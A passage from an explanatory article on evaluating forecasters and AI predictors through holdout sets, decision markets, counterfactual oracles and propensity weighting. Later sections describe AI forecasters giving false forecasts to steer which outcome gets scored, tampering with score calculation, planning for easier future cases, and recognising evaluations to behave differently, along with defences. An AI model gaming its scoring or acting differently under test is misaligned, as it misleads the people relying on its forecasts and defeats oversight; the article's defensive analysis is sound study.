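where *n* is the size of the holdout set, *k*₁ is the cost of a case without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) is the cost of a case scored by a model trained on *n* withheld cases. They prove that there is a single best size under four conditions. The cost of a withheld case must not depend on how many there are, more training data must always help, a model with enough data must do better than no model, and each extra case must help less than the one before. Staff who learn to guess the missing scores would break the first condition.

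A simple version shows how the best size depends on *N*. Suppose each withheld case costs *k* extra harms, and a model trained on *n* cases leads to *a*/√*n* extra harms in each remaining case. The total is

*kn* + (*a*/√*n*) × (*N* − *n*).

If *n* is a small share of *N*, the second part is close to *aN*/√*n*. Withholding one more case then adds *k* harms and prevents about *aN*/(2*n*^(3/2)). The total is lowest when these are equal, which gives

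*n* = (*aN*/2*k*)^(2/3).

With *k* = 0.3, as in the high-risk group, and an illustrative *a* = 0.6, the best size is 464 out of 10,000 cases, or 4.6%. For a million cases it is 10,000, or 1%. Without the approximation, 464 becomes 479, but the difference hardly matters, because withholding 100 cases too many or too few raises the total by only about 1%.

The exponent of 2/3 here and the one in the theorem come from different assumptions. The simple version assumes that harm is proportional to the typical error, which shrinks as 1/√*n*. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that harm is proportional to the squared error, which shrinks as 1/*n*. With a fixed schedule of updates, the best holdout size in their model grows only as √*N*. Their exponent of 2/3 applies to the total cost, which grows as *N*^(2/3) when updates also become more frequent.

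They applied the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They imagined a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year that updates its score every five years and gives aspirin to the 10% of women at highest risk. Of the roughly 400,000 pregnancies in five years, the best number to withhold the score from was 10,271 by one method of estimation and 13,313 by another. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases in that time was 8,172 with the smaller set and 8,164 with the larger one. By their figures, withholding the score from 10,271 women would lead to about 30 extra cases.

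These numbers are only a rough guide. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues didn't have the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how quickly the score improves with training. They also write that aspirin lowers the risk by 37%, but their formula uses a 63% reduction. Their advice to err on the side of a larger set is less attractive to the people in the set, but it is sound if the only aim is to minimise the total, because a set that is too small can make the model much worse for everyone else.

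### Spending a fixed budget of harm

Once an organisation has decided how much harm it will accept, it can reduce the random error in its estimate by withholding different shares of different kinds of case. Suppose group *g* has *N*_g cases, the organisation withholds a share *e*_g of them, and each one costs *c*_g extra harms. Let *σ*_g be the standard deviation, within the group, of whatever the evaluator is averaging, such as the squared error. If the organisation draws a fixed number from each group, the variance of the weighted estimate falls as the following sum falls:

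Σ *N*_g*σ*_g² / *e*_g.

The total harm is

Σ *N*_g*e*_g*c*_g.

A small increase in *e*_g reduces the first sum at a rate of *N*_g*σ*_g²/*e*_g² and raises the second at a rate of *N*_g*c*_g. If one extra harm reduced the variance more in one group than in another, the organisation could do better by moving some of its withholding there. The best plan therefore makes *σ*_g²/(*e*_g²*c*_g) equal in every group, which means that

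*e*_g is proportional to *σ*_g / √*c*_g.

The organisation should withhold more cases in groups where the results vary most and where leaving a case alone costs least. The withholding rate should be inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per withheld case, so if each withheld case costs four times as much in one group as in another with equally variable results, the first group should have half the withholding rate.

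This rule explains why Stripe let through very few of the payments that its model scored as almost certainly fraudulent. Suppose a payments firm wants to know what share of its blocked payments are fraudulent, and each fraud it lets through costs €100. Half the blocked payments are borderline, with a 50% chance of fraud, and half are near-certain, with a 98% chance. For borderline payments, the standard deviation of the outcome is 0.5 and the expected cost of letting one through is €50. For near-certain payments, the figures are 0.14 and €98. Under the rule, the firm lets through borderline payments at five times the rate of near-certain ones. For the same precision, this costs about 39% less than letting both kinds through at the same rate.

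The saving depends on the scores being roughly right. If some of the "near-certain" payments come from an unusual but honest group of customers, the outcomes there vary more than the firm thinks, and with a very low rate it will be slow to find out. A minimum rate for every group protects against both this and very large weights.

For comparing two forecasters, the relevant quantity is the difference between their squared errors. If they give forecasts *p*₁ and *p*₂ to a group with harm rate *q*, its standard deviation is

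2|*p*₁ − *p*₂| × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

The AI and its rival agree about the low-risk cases, so those cases don't help to rank them, and an evaluator who only wants a ranking need not withhold any of them. The evaluator can also run both forecasters silently on all the cases and withhold mainly those where they disagree most, which avoids harm that would not help to choose between them.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, use a related idea to choose applicants for job interviews. Among applicants with the same predicted chance of being hired, their algorithm selects those whose predictions are least certain, because interviewing them provides more information. Li and colleagues estimate that 27% of the algorithm's choices would be hired, compared with 10% of those chosen by human recruiters, and that the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic would rise from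 9.4% to 24.3%. Applicants chosen for the information they provide gain an opportunity, unlike patients from whom a warning is withheld. Because the algorithm doesn't choose at random, its choices don't provide the known propensities that an unbiased audit needs.

### How long to continue

In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) considers a lender that must lend to applicants to learn whether they would repay. If the lender values money now more than money later, it should be lenient at first, because early loans provide useful information. It should become stricter as evidence accumulates, and stop lending for good if the estimated repayment rate falls below a threshold. If it cares only about its average return over an unlimited future, it should always keep some chance of lending.

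Wei assumes that applicants are all alike and that their chance of repaying never changes. In practice it may change, and a lender that has stopped lending won't find out. This is a reason for an organisation that expects to use the same AI for years to keep doing some checking. One that plans to replace its AI in six months has less to gain from it.

Medical trials normally have stopping rules based on harm. In the kidney-alert trial, the guidelines called for stopping if a halfway analysis showed that alerts helped (*p* ≤ 0.001) or did harm (*p* ≤ 0.005). The analysis combined all the hospitals and took place before the two non-teaching hospitals had enrolled anyone, so it couldn't have detected the excess deaths there. An organisation that uses a holdout set at several sites should check for harm at each site separately, and keep checking after new sites join.

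A rule that stops withholding forecasts as soon as the tool clearly helps does not suit a permanent holdout set, because it would end the checks on every good tool. In the worked example, 30 withheld forecasts would be enough to trigger this rule. About 12 of those cases would end in harm, compared with about 27 of the first 270 cases in which managers saw the forecast, and the difference would easily pass the 0.001 threshold. The organisation would then know that the forecasts had helped so far, but not whether they would still help in two years.

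A better plan is to stop withholding forecasts when the estimate is precise enough for the decision at hand, or when the harm exceeds an agreed limit, and to run another short check later. The gap between checks should depend on how quickly conditions change. Between checks there are no current baseline outcomes, but people get useful forecasts that the software would otherwise still be withholding.

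### The ethics of withholding a useful forecast

The strongest objection to withholding forecasts is that the organisation knowingly gives some people worse care. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, describe random withholding as a trial that never ends, and object that once clinicians rely on a tool and it has become standard care, its absence may put patients at risk or unfairly reduce the attention they get. The software's log would identify everyone whose forecast was withheld. If 40 out of 100 of them come to harm, about 30 of those 40 would have been spared if staff had seen their forecasts, although nobody could say which 30.

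Not checking also harms people, but they are harder to identify. Ansari and colleagues warn that a hospital misled by its own records may update or abandon a good model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a holdout set confines the harm from poor predictions to the people in it, whereas the alternatives spread inaccuracy over the whole population. In the worked example, withholding 100 forecasts raises the risk for 100 people by 30 points, while wrongly replacing the AI would raise it by the same amount for 1,000 people a year. Concern for individuals is therefore not enough to rule out the check, since each person harmed by a mistaken replacement loses just as much.

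Even so, a lower total doesn't settle whether an organisation may impose the burden on people who haven't agreed to it. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, conclude that every option, including never updating a model and updating it without a holdout set, violates some principle of medical ethics. They think the answer depends on the tool.

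They consider withholding scores more acceptable for SPARRA, a Scottish model that estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors see the scores but have many other reasons for their decisions, and any harm from a missing score is likely to be small and slow. For the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, they reject withholding scores even with consent, because a missed warning could quickly be fatal.

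That judgement assumes that the sepsis warnings help. Amusa and colleagues cite a test of a widely used commercial sepsis model, which flagged 18% of all hospital patients but detected only 7% of the sepsis cases that had gone undertreated. Withholding warnings from a tool that performs that badly might harm nobody and even help by reducing false alarms. The seriousness of the disease isn't evidence that the warning works, but where a missed warning could be fatal, an organisation has good reason to look for other evidence before it withholds any warnings.

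The usual justification for randomising patients is clinical equipoise, which means genuine uncertainty among experts about which option is better. Chislett and colleagues argue that equipoise can justify a holdout set only when a tool is new. Once a hospital knows that the tool helps, the uncertainty is gone, and if the tool doesn't help, there is no reason to use it. They therefore defend later holdout sets as a way to keep the tool accurate, not as research.

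This makes the launch the best time for a large check, when doubt is greatest and nobody yet depends on the tool. But doubt can return later, because evidence from five years ago may be a poor guide to a tool's value once treatments and patients have changed. A hospital that is unsure whether the tool still helps has a stronger case for a new check than one that withholds forecasts out of routine.

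Asking people for consent before putting them in the holdout set would respect their choices, but volunteers may differ from everyone else. If healthier patients volunteer more often, a model trained on the holdout set will underestimate other people's risk. In child protection, asking may be impossible, because families often never learn that someone has reported them.

The kidney-alert trial went ahead without patients' consent. *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (The BMJ, 2021), by the trial's lead author, explains that an ethics board can waive consent if a study doesn't infringe patients' rights or welfare, couldn't feasibly take place with consent, and poses no more than minimal risk. Asking for consent would have told patients about their kidney injury, and they might have told their doctors. The deaths at the non-teaching hospitals made the researchers doubt their belief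 that an alert containing only information had to be low-risk. The article adds that a hospital may be able to use an alert on everyone with no real oversight, yet be unable to study whether it is safe.

A compromise is to tell everyone that the organisation sometimes withholds forecasts and let people opt out. Forecasts are never withheld for those who opt out, so the results apply only to those who remain. This still includes more people than asking for volunteers would, because people who express no preference stay in. Chislett and colleagues think withholding forecasts without consent could damage trust in the health system, which is another reason to be open about it.

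Delaying a forecast adds less risk for each person than withholding it entirely, but it can cause more harm in total because the evaluator needs more cases. Suppose 40% of the high-risk group would come to harm without action, with the harms spread evenly over ten weeks, and managers see the forecast after two. About 8% of cases will end in harm before managers can act. If their action still cuts the remaining risk by three-quarters, another 8% will end in harm later, for a total of 16%. Immediate action would have kept the total to 10%, so delay adds 6 points of risk per person, compared with 30 for withholding the forecast entirely. But the evaluator now sees only two weeks of baseline outcomes. Estimating the harm rate with the same relative precision as 100 fully withheld cases would take about 770 delayed ones, and would lead to about 46 extra harms instead of 30. The number of extra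 harms is higher still if late action is less effective, as with sepsis.

Introducing a tool site by site is another form of delay. Every site gets the tool eventually, and those still waiting provide baseline outcomes. This suits an organisation that can't install the tool everywhere at once, since some sites would have to wait anyway. However, there are no new baseline outcomes once the last site starts.

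A random draw is fair in that everyone has the same chance of missing out, but missing out may harm some people more than others. Grimon and Mills found that the child-protection tool reduced harm most among disadvantaged children, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. If that pattern is real, withholding the tool from every group at the same rate would harm those children more. Withholding a tool by hospital or district means a whole community goes without it, a problem Chislett and colleagues compare to a "postcode lottery".

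Repeated draws can also fall on the same person. Someone with ten high-risk forecasts, each with a 10% chance of being withheld, has a 65% chance of having at least one withheld. The software can limit each person to one withheld forecast a year, provided that it records how this changes the probability of withholding later forecasts. Where the harm is financial, the organisation can also compensate whoever bears it. For example, a payments firm that deliberately lets a fraudulent payment through could refund the merchant.

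## Forecasters that adapt to how they are scored

In the cases so far, the forecasts would have been the same whether or not anyone checked them. That changes when a company pays a consultant for accuracy, or when a developer trains an AI to reduce its error or keeps the version with the lowest error. The consultant then has a reason to give the forecasts that score best, and training pushes the AI the same way even if nobody intends it. If the forecast affects which outcome the evaluator sees, the best-scoring forecast may be false.

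### When a false forecast scores better

Suppose a decision maker has to choose between action A, which succeeds 60% of the time, and action B, which succeeds 10% of the time. A forecaster who knows both figures gives a forecast for each action. The decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast and scores only that forecast, because the other action has no outcome.

If the forecaster truthfully gives A a 60% chance of success and B a 10% chance, the decision maker takes A, and the expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If the forecaster instead says that A has only a 5% chance, the decision maker takes B, and the honest 10% forecast for B has an expected score of 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster scores better by lying, even though the lie cuts the chance of success from 60% to 10%. Nobody tries A, so the record can't be used to show that the 5%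 forecast was false.

The lie helps the forecaster because B's outcome is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who falsely predicts a terrible traffic jam on a road where traffic is hard to predict. Drivers switch to a more predictable road, so the false forecast is never scored.

Paying forecasters for improving on earlier forecasts creates a different temptation. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed "decision markets", in which experts take turns revising a public forecast for each possible action. The decision maker picks an action, pays the experts for how much they improved the forecast for that action, and cancels the payments for the other actions.

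*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how an expert can profit by steering a company to the option the expert thinks is worse. In its example, a company uses a prediction market to choose between solar and wind energy, and pays experts only for improving the forecast for the option it chooses. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last expert to take part agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, because the expert improved only the solar forecast. If the expert also claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar and pays the expert for improving the solar forecast.

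### Giving every action a chance

In 2010, Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule can make honest forecasting the best strategy in a decision market if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, extends this result to any decision rule that can give an action zero probability. If two experts disagree only about that action, no score can reward both of them for saying what they believe, because nobody will see its outcome.

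One remedy is to give every action some chance of being chosen and to divide the score by the chosen action's probability. This is inverse-propensity weighting again, used here to keep the forecaster honest. For example, the decision maker might take the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time.

| Forecast | Expected score if the decision maker takes A | Expected score if the decision maker takes B | Expected total |
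|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: A 60%, B 10% | 0.24 / 0.9 = 0.27 (90% chance) | 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.90 (10% chance) | 0.33 |
| Lie: A 5%, B 10% | 0.5425 / 0.1 = 5.43 (10% chance) | 0.09 / 0.9 = 0.10 (90% chance) | 0.63 |

The evaluator divides the score for each action by the chance of taking that action. The forecaster gets the score with that same chance, so the chance cancels out. The totals are 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 for the truth and 0.5425 + 0.09 = 0.63 for the lie under any decision rule that gives every action a nonzero chance. The forecaster can still influence the decision but gains nothing by doing so.

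Randomising without the division isn't enough. With the same 90/10 rule and ordinary scores, the lie would get 0.135 and the truth 0.225, and lower scores are better. For the truth to score best in this example without the division, the decision maker would have to take the action with the lower forecast almost a third of the time.

Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. Students will neglect the questions that are less likely to be marked, unless those questions count for correspondingly more when they are marked.

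The guarantee applies only to forecasters who care solely about their average score, and only about the score for the forecast they are making now. Someone who forecasts repeatedly in the same market might still mislead the other experts to profit from correcting them later.

### What the remedy costs

The decision maker has to make some choices that look bad. Taking B 10% of the time lowers the success rate from 60% to 55%. Taking it 1% of the time lowers the rate only to 59.5%, but makes the scores more extreme. If B then succeeds despite its 10% forecast, the honest forecaster's penalty is 0.81 / 0.01 = 81, compared with a usual penalty of less than 0.4. A lie about A would also go unpunished 99% of the time, which might tempt a forecaster willing to gamble.

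When the scores determine payments, a small chance of choosing an action can also expose the payer to a ruinous payment. Chen and colleagues prove that the decision maker's worst-case loss has no limit if the chance of choosing some action can get arbitrarily close to zero. They suggest using a budget to set a minimum chance for each action. If the largest unweighted payment for B's forecast would be $500 and the budget is $10,000, B needs at least a 5% chance, because $500 divided by 0.05 is $10,000. The decision maker gives every action its minimum and adds whatever is left to the preferred action. If the minimums add up to more than 100%, the budget is too small.

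Forecasters face large losses too. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) proposes a version in which forecasters buy securities instead of receiving scores. If an action has a 10% chance of being taken, its security pays $10 if the decision maker takes that action and the predicted outcome occurs. Forecasters pay in advance, so they can't lose more than they paid, but they lose whatever they spent on actions that the decision maker didn't take.

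The remedy also depends on forecasters believing that the decision maker will take the worse action when the draw selects it. Chen and colleagues doubt this. In their example, a manager has to be willing to hire the slower of two software developers, which they call "simply not credible behavior". However, the forecasters only need to trust that every action has some chance of being selected, so the decision maker can set the exact chances after seeing the forecasts. Software that makes the draw and carries out the result would be easier to trust than a manager's promise, but few organisations would let software hire someone.

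### Scoring when people choose the action

If software chooses the action at random, the evaluator knows the probability of that action and can divide by it to get the weight. If a doctor chooses after reading the forecast, the evaluator has to estimate that probability, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether an unbiased estimate of the weight exists.

They also prove that replacing the Brier score with another score that depends only on the outcome and the forecast for the action taken won't solve the problem. Their theorem covers any such score under which a perfect forecast of something unpredictable can do worse than a slightly wrong forecast of something more predictable. With the Brier score, where lower is better, a correct forecast of 60% gets 0.24 on average, while a forecast of 20% gets 0.10 when the true chance is 10%. For every score the theorem covers, there is some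 way of responding to forecasts that makes a false one score best. This is true even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action, and even if every action always has some chance of being taken.

For example, suppose B is cheap, and the decision maker takes B whenever its forecast is at least 20% and otherwise takes A. An honest forecaster gets 0.24, because the decision maker takes A. A forecaster who exaggerates B's chance to 20% gets 0.10, because the decision maker takes B. The forecast on record is then wrong, unlike in the original example, where the forecaster lied only about the action that nobody took.

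Boeken and colleagues' alternative is to stop penalising forecasters for unpredictability that they can't avoid. Their score estimates only the penalty for stating the wrong probability. If people took the same action in *n* similar cases with the same forecast *f*, and a share *s* of them succeeded, the score is

(*s* − *f*)² − *s*(1 − *s*) / (*n* − 1).

The subtraction removes the part of the gap that would arise by chance. The score therefore averages (*q* − *f*)², where *q* is the true probability. An honest forecaster averages zero whichever action people take, and exaggerating B's chance to 20% adds a penalty of 0.01.

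Under the alternative score, the original lie also averages zero because nobody takes A, so the forecaster neither gains nor loses by telling it. The lie lowers the forecaster's average score only if people sometimes take A, although the evaluator doesn't need to know how often. The evaluator does need at least two outcomes for each action, from cases with the same probability of success, so the score is practical for a large group of similar cases but not for a single investment.

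Another option is to reward the forecaster for how well the decision turns out. If each success is worth one point, telling the truth scores 0.6 points on average and lying scores 0.1, with no need to randomise. But forecasts of 99% for A and 1% for B would also score 0.6. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small bonus for accuracy can make the forecast for the chosen action honest too. The bonus must be too small to make a worse action worth recommending, which in this example means less than half a point, the difference between the two success rates.

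This might suit a human adviser, but it is a poor fit for an AI that is only supposed to predict, because it rewards the AI for what happens in the world.

### Training an AI on withheld answers

The counterfactual oracle avoids the problem by rewarding an AI only for answers that nobody read. If the decision maker can't see the forecasts, the forecasts can't affect which action gets scored. If the decision maker would choose between A and B by tossing a coin, the truth gets a better expected score (0.165) than the lie (0.316). The scores don't need weights, because ordinary scores reward honesty when the chance of each action doesn't depend on the forecast. But if the decision maker would never take B without advice, training will not correct the AI's forecasts for B.

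This removes the AI's reward for steering the outcome of the case it is asked about. In 2019, commenters on Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* discussed several ways an AI might still learn to steer events.

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner pointed out that a physical computer calculates the score, and an AI might find a way to tamper with the calculation. A reply suggested storing the answer with as little processing as possible, then comparing it with the outcome using a simple formula. This gives the AI much less opportunity to interfere than having people read the answer before they decide the reward.

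The discussion then turned to a harder problem. Scores during training can't distinguish a model that tries to make its answer match the outcome from one that tries to make the computer record a low error, because the two behave identically until the second has a chance to tamper. Even the first might change the outcome to match its answer if it could. Commenters concluded that training must somehow produce a model that acts as if it had no influence over the outcome, and that researchers might have to examine how a model works internally to check that it does. Dai originally wrote that tampering couldn't happen under this design, but later added a note about having changed position.

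Another objection was that several oracles might learn from one another, since people may still read one oracle's answer when another's is withheld. Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulated companies show how much this could matter. A company that would make 6 if nobody saw a prediction makes 4.2 plus 60% of any prediction that people see. Suppose two identical oracles each withhold 10% of their answers, using separate draws, and people who see either answer react in the same way. In 90% of the cases that train one oracle, people have seen the other's prediction. Training then pushes both oracles towards the figure *p* that satisfies

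*p* = 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (4.2 + 0.6*p*),

which is about 9.5. Each oracle on its own would have learned the correct baseline of 6. A shared draw would bring both back to 6, but it requires cooperation between organisations that may be competitors.

### Models that plan for later cases

A model might also use the answers people do read to make later cases easier to predict. In the two-action example, a year of forecasts that understated A's chance might persuade the decision maker to stop choosing A. The later withheld cases would then all involve B, and the model's expected score would fall from 0.24 to 0.09.

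Whether training would produce such a model depends on the method. One commenter imagined an algorithm that completely scrambles a model after every failure and leaves it unchanged after every success. If the algorithm runs for long enough, the model it ends up with will be one that keeps succeeding, possibly by arranging easy cases for itself. Someone pointed out in reply that gradient descent, the usual method, adjusts the model to reduce the error in the current case, which pushes it away from accepting a larger error now for a smaller one later. The commenter agreed, but thought the argument still applied to evolutionary methods, which keep the models that do best over time.

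The reply is persuasive for the counterfactual oracle as long as the model can't predict the draw. A misleading answer is useful only if people read it, but the model has to answer before anyone knows whether they will. If the answer is withheld, the model is penalised for the error. The commenters disagreed about whether this is enough. One thought that training might more easily produce a model with long-term aims than one that considers only the current case, even if it never rewards those aims.

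### Choosing between versions of a predictor

A developer who uses gradient descent can bring the problem back by choosing between finished models. Suppose one version of an AI tells the truth about A and B, and another understates A. Each advises a different department for a year. The developer keeps the second version because its error is 0.09 and the first version's is 0.24, although nobody trained it to mislead anyone.

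In their design for LawZero's Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues prohibit rewarding, penalising, ranking or selecting a version of the model during training because of what happens, or is likely to happen, when people use its answers. The developer therefore may not choose between saved versions by their errors after deployment. The developer may choose by how well each version fits a fixed set of data, how well calibrated it is on those data, or how it does on a fixed set of tests.

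The developer can still add outcomes observed after deployment to the data for a later training run, as ordinary observations. Bengio and colleagues argue that a model gains nothing in its own training by manipulating those future data, because its dataset is already fixed. Their argument is theoretical, and they accept that it is hard to confirm from a model's behaviour that its training met the formal version of this requirement.

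The rule still allows several uses of an audit of deployed forecasts. Users can use it to judge how far to trust the forecasts, and the developer can use it to detect that conditions have changed. An audit that leads the organisation to withdraw the AI is a more difficult case, because withdrawal is also a form of selection. Selection puts little pressure on future systems to steer events when the organisation withdraws one bad system, but much more when it tests dozens of versions on live users and always keeps the best.

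An organisation can choose between versions of a forecaster more safely by using cases where it withheld the answers. It can record the outcomes of those cases in a fixed dataset and use it to compare new versions that nobody has yet used. Those versions can't have influenced the outcomes, so they can't have lowered their error that way. The organisation should not judge the version that was in use at the time on the same terms, because its published answers may have changed what happened in later withheld cases.

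### Models that recognise tests

Even a correctly calculated score can mislead if the AI behaves differently when it detects a test. Bengio and colleagues cite several recent studies in which language models showed signs of recognising evaluations and behaved differently as a result. These studies didn't test forecasting systems, but many AI forecasters are built on the same kind of model. Standard test questions may be easy to recognise because their wording, dates or difficulty can differ from those of questions in real use. A model may also recognise a silent trial if it can see anything showing that nobody is using its answers yet.

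If software selects the test cases at random after the model has answered, even a more capable model cannot tell while answering whether a case will be a test, because the selection has not happened yet.

This protection works only if the model can't predict which answers will be withheld. If software withholds the answer in every odd-numbered case, as in Dane County, a model that can see the case number may work out the rule. The software should store the model's answer in each case, then draw a random number to decide whether to withhold it, and keep the result where the model can't read it.

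Repeated forecasts about the same case can also reveal the result of the draw to the AI. If a hospital's AI forecasts a high risk and the patient's next records show no response from staff, the AI could infer that nobody saw the warning. Its later forecasts for that patient could then differ from what it would forecast if staff were reading. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring only the first forecast for each patient, which the AI makes before any draw.

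## Checking forecasts when no answers were withheld at random

Many organisations have never withheld a forecast at random, but their records contain cases where staff didn't act on the forecast, for example because a clinic had no free appointments, a patient refused treatment, or a manager didn't believe a warning. An evaluator can weight these cases by one divided by their propensity, as with withheld answers. But nobody set these propensities, so the evaluator has to estimate them. The result then depends on the two other conditions that weighting requires, as well as positivity.

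One assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that among cases with the same recorded facts, those that staff left alone are neither safer nor riskier than those they acted on. This fails whenever staff know something relevant that nobody wrote down. For example, a doctor may treat only one of two patients with identical charts because that patient looks sicker.

The other is consistency, which means a case recorded as "left alone" really was. Boyer and colleagues warn that this can fail when one label covers several versions of a treatment, which is likely in health records that nobody designed for the purpose. If nurses check some "untreated" patients every hour, the records show how those patients fare with extra care.

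### When staff skip the cases they think are safe

Suppose again that half of the 1,000 high-risk cases have a 60% risk and half have a 20% risk, and that only the managers can tell which are which. The organisation withholds no forecasts, and each one prompts a manager to look at the case. The managers take no action on half of the 20%-risk cases but only 5% of the 60%-risk cases.

| Half of the group | Cases | Left alone | Harms among those left alone |
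|---|---|---|---|
| Safer (20% risk) | 500 | 250 | 50 |
| Riskier (60% risk) | 500 | 25 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 275 | 65 |

An auditor who looks only at the 275 untreated cases will find that 24% ended in harm and may conclude that the AI's forecast was much too high. On these cases, the rival that forecast 10% gets a better Brier score (0.199) than the AI (0.207).

Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, prove that the untreated cases will understate the risk if, even among people with the same model inputs, staff are more likely to treat those who would come to harm without treatment. This is true even if the treatment does nothing, because the error comes from which people staff left untreated.

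### From records to an estimate

The evaluator begins by listing everything that influenced the decision to act and might also affect the outcome, which usually means asking the staff. The list can include facts that the AI never had. Coston and colleagues call it "runtime confounding" when such a fact is in the records but isn't available to the model when it makes a forecast. The list should leave out anything that happened after the decision, since the action may have changed it.

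Suppose the managers in the example noted which half they thought each case belonged to. The evaluator can then estimate the propensities from how often managers left each kind of case alone, which gives 50% and 5%. With real records, the evaluator would fit a statistical model to many facts about each case.

The next step is to weight the cases left alone, counting each safer one twice and each riskier one 20 times. The estimated number of harms without action is then 50 × 2 + 15 × 20 = 400, or 40% of the group.

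Finally, the evaluator compares this with an outcome model, which uses the untreated cases to predict what would have happened to all 1,000 without treatment. The model's estimated harm rates are 20% and 60% in the two halves, which again implies 400 harms. Boyer and colleagues suggest relying more on weighting when the outcome is very rare or the evaluator understands how staff made their decisions, and more on the outcome model when the evaluator understands what causes the outcome. A doubly robust estimate uses both methods.

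If the managers left no notes, every case looks the same to the evaluator. The estimated propensity is 27.5% for every case, and both methods give a harm rate of 24%. Their agreement doesn't show that the rate is right, because both methods are missing the same information. The weights also sum to 1,000, as they should, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the problem either.

A failure of consistency is just as hard to detect. Suppose managers telephoned the 25 riskier people they otherwise left alone, and the calls cut those people's risk from 60% to 40%. About 10 of the 25 would then come to harm, and the weighted estimate would be 30% even if the notes were perfect.

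When both assumptions hold, the 275 untreated cases give a margin of error of about 10 points, roughly the same as 100 cases withheld at random. The larger number of cases helps little because 25 of the 275 carry half of the total weight.

### Heart disease and liver transplants

Boyer and colleagues first tested these methods on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. In one simulation, the average squared error on the recorded outcomes was 2.9 for one model and 5.5 for another. Without treatment, the true errors were 3.6 and 1.0, so the recorded outcomes had put the models in the wrong order. Weighting recovered both true errors. In another simulation, they deliberately used wrong models. A wrong propensity model made the weighted estimate of the error 4.7% too high, and a wrong outcome model made the outcome-based estimate 2.9% too high. In both cases the doubly robust estimate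 was off by no more than 0.2%.

Boyer and colleagues then used data from a study of cardiovascular disease in six American communities to predict people's ten-year risk without statins. Of the 4,149 participants who met their criteria, 288 had a heart attack or stroke or died of coronary heart disease. They fitted an ordinary model, which ignored that some people started statins, and a second model that used weights to predict the risk without statins. The table gives four estimates of each model's average squared error.

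| Method | Ordinary model | Statin-free model |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes, no adjustment | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Outcome model | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| Weighting | 0.109 | 0.099 |
| Doubly robust | 0.090 | 0.087 |

The ordinary model does slightly better than the other on the recorded outcomes and slightly worse on all three adjusted estimates, but these differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The estimates show more clearly that both models would have larger errors in a population without statins than they have on the recorded outcomes. The size of the increase is uncertain because the three adjusted methods disagree when they should give about the same answer. Boyer and colleagues conclude that the propensity model, the outcome model or both may be wrong.

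In *Prediction under interventions*, Ruth Keogh and Nan van Geloven tested weighting on forecasts of when an event will happen. They simulated patients who started treatment at various times, and made forecasts for two strategies, never treating and always treating. For each strategy, they simulated a "perfect" dataset in which every patient followed it, to measure how accurate the forecasts really were. They compared weighting with the simpler method of checking forecasts only against patients who happened to follow the strategy.

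The forecasts were correct in the first scenario, too high in the second, and based on a badly measured predictor in the third. Weighting assessed the forecasts correctly each time. The simpler method made the correct forecasts for untreated patients look worse than giving everyone the average risk, and it made the forecasts that were too high look better than they were. Keogh and van Geloven then broke the assumptions on purpose. Weighting was biased too, but less so than the simpler method in 58 of 64 comparisons. That is encouraging, but they chose how badly to break the assumptions, and nobody knows how badly those assumptions fail in a real hospital.

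They also applied the method to 43,190 people on the American waiting list for a liver transplant. A model predicted each person's risk, over three years, of dying or becoming too ill to stay on the list. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one, and both were close to the weighted estimates of what would happen. But the model was much better at ranking people by risk without a transplant than with one. Given two people without a transplant, it gave the higher risk to the one who would deteriorate first about 75% of the time, compared with 56% for two people with a transplant. A surgeon could therefore use it to see who most needs a liver, but it is little help in predicting who would do best with one.

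Checks like these have been rare. Keogh and van Geloven cite a 2021 review of 13 studies that predicted outcomes under particular treatments. None of the studies had assessed how good their predictions were.

### When a refusal hides the outcome

Refusing someone a loan or bail hides the outcome, as happened at Monedo and in Dane County. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, named this problem. It affects many people, since over 60% of Americans live in places that use risk tools in pretrial decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

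As in Dane County, an AI's refusals are easier to check than its approvals. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that wanted to automate small loans but had repayment records only for loans that a human officer had approved. A mistaken approval costs the lender money, while a mistaken refusal mostly harms the applicant and never appears in the data.

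The evaluator can weight approved cases by the inverse of their chance of approval, but this requires the same assumptions as before. Loans are more complicated because an applicant can also turn down the bank's offer, perhaps after getting a better one elsewhere. Some people also have no chance of approval. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of defendants ineligible for bail.

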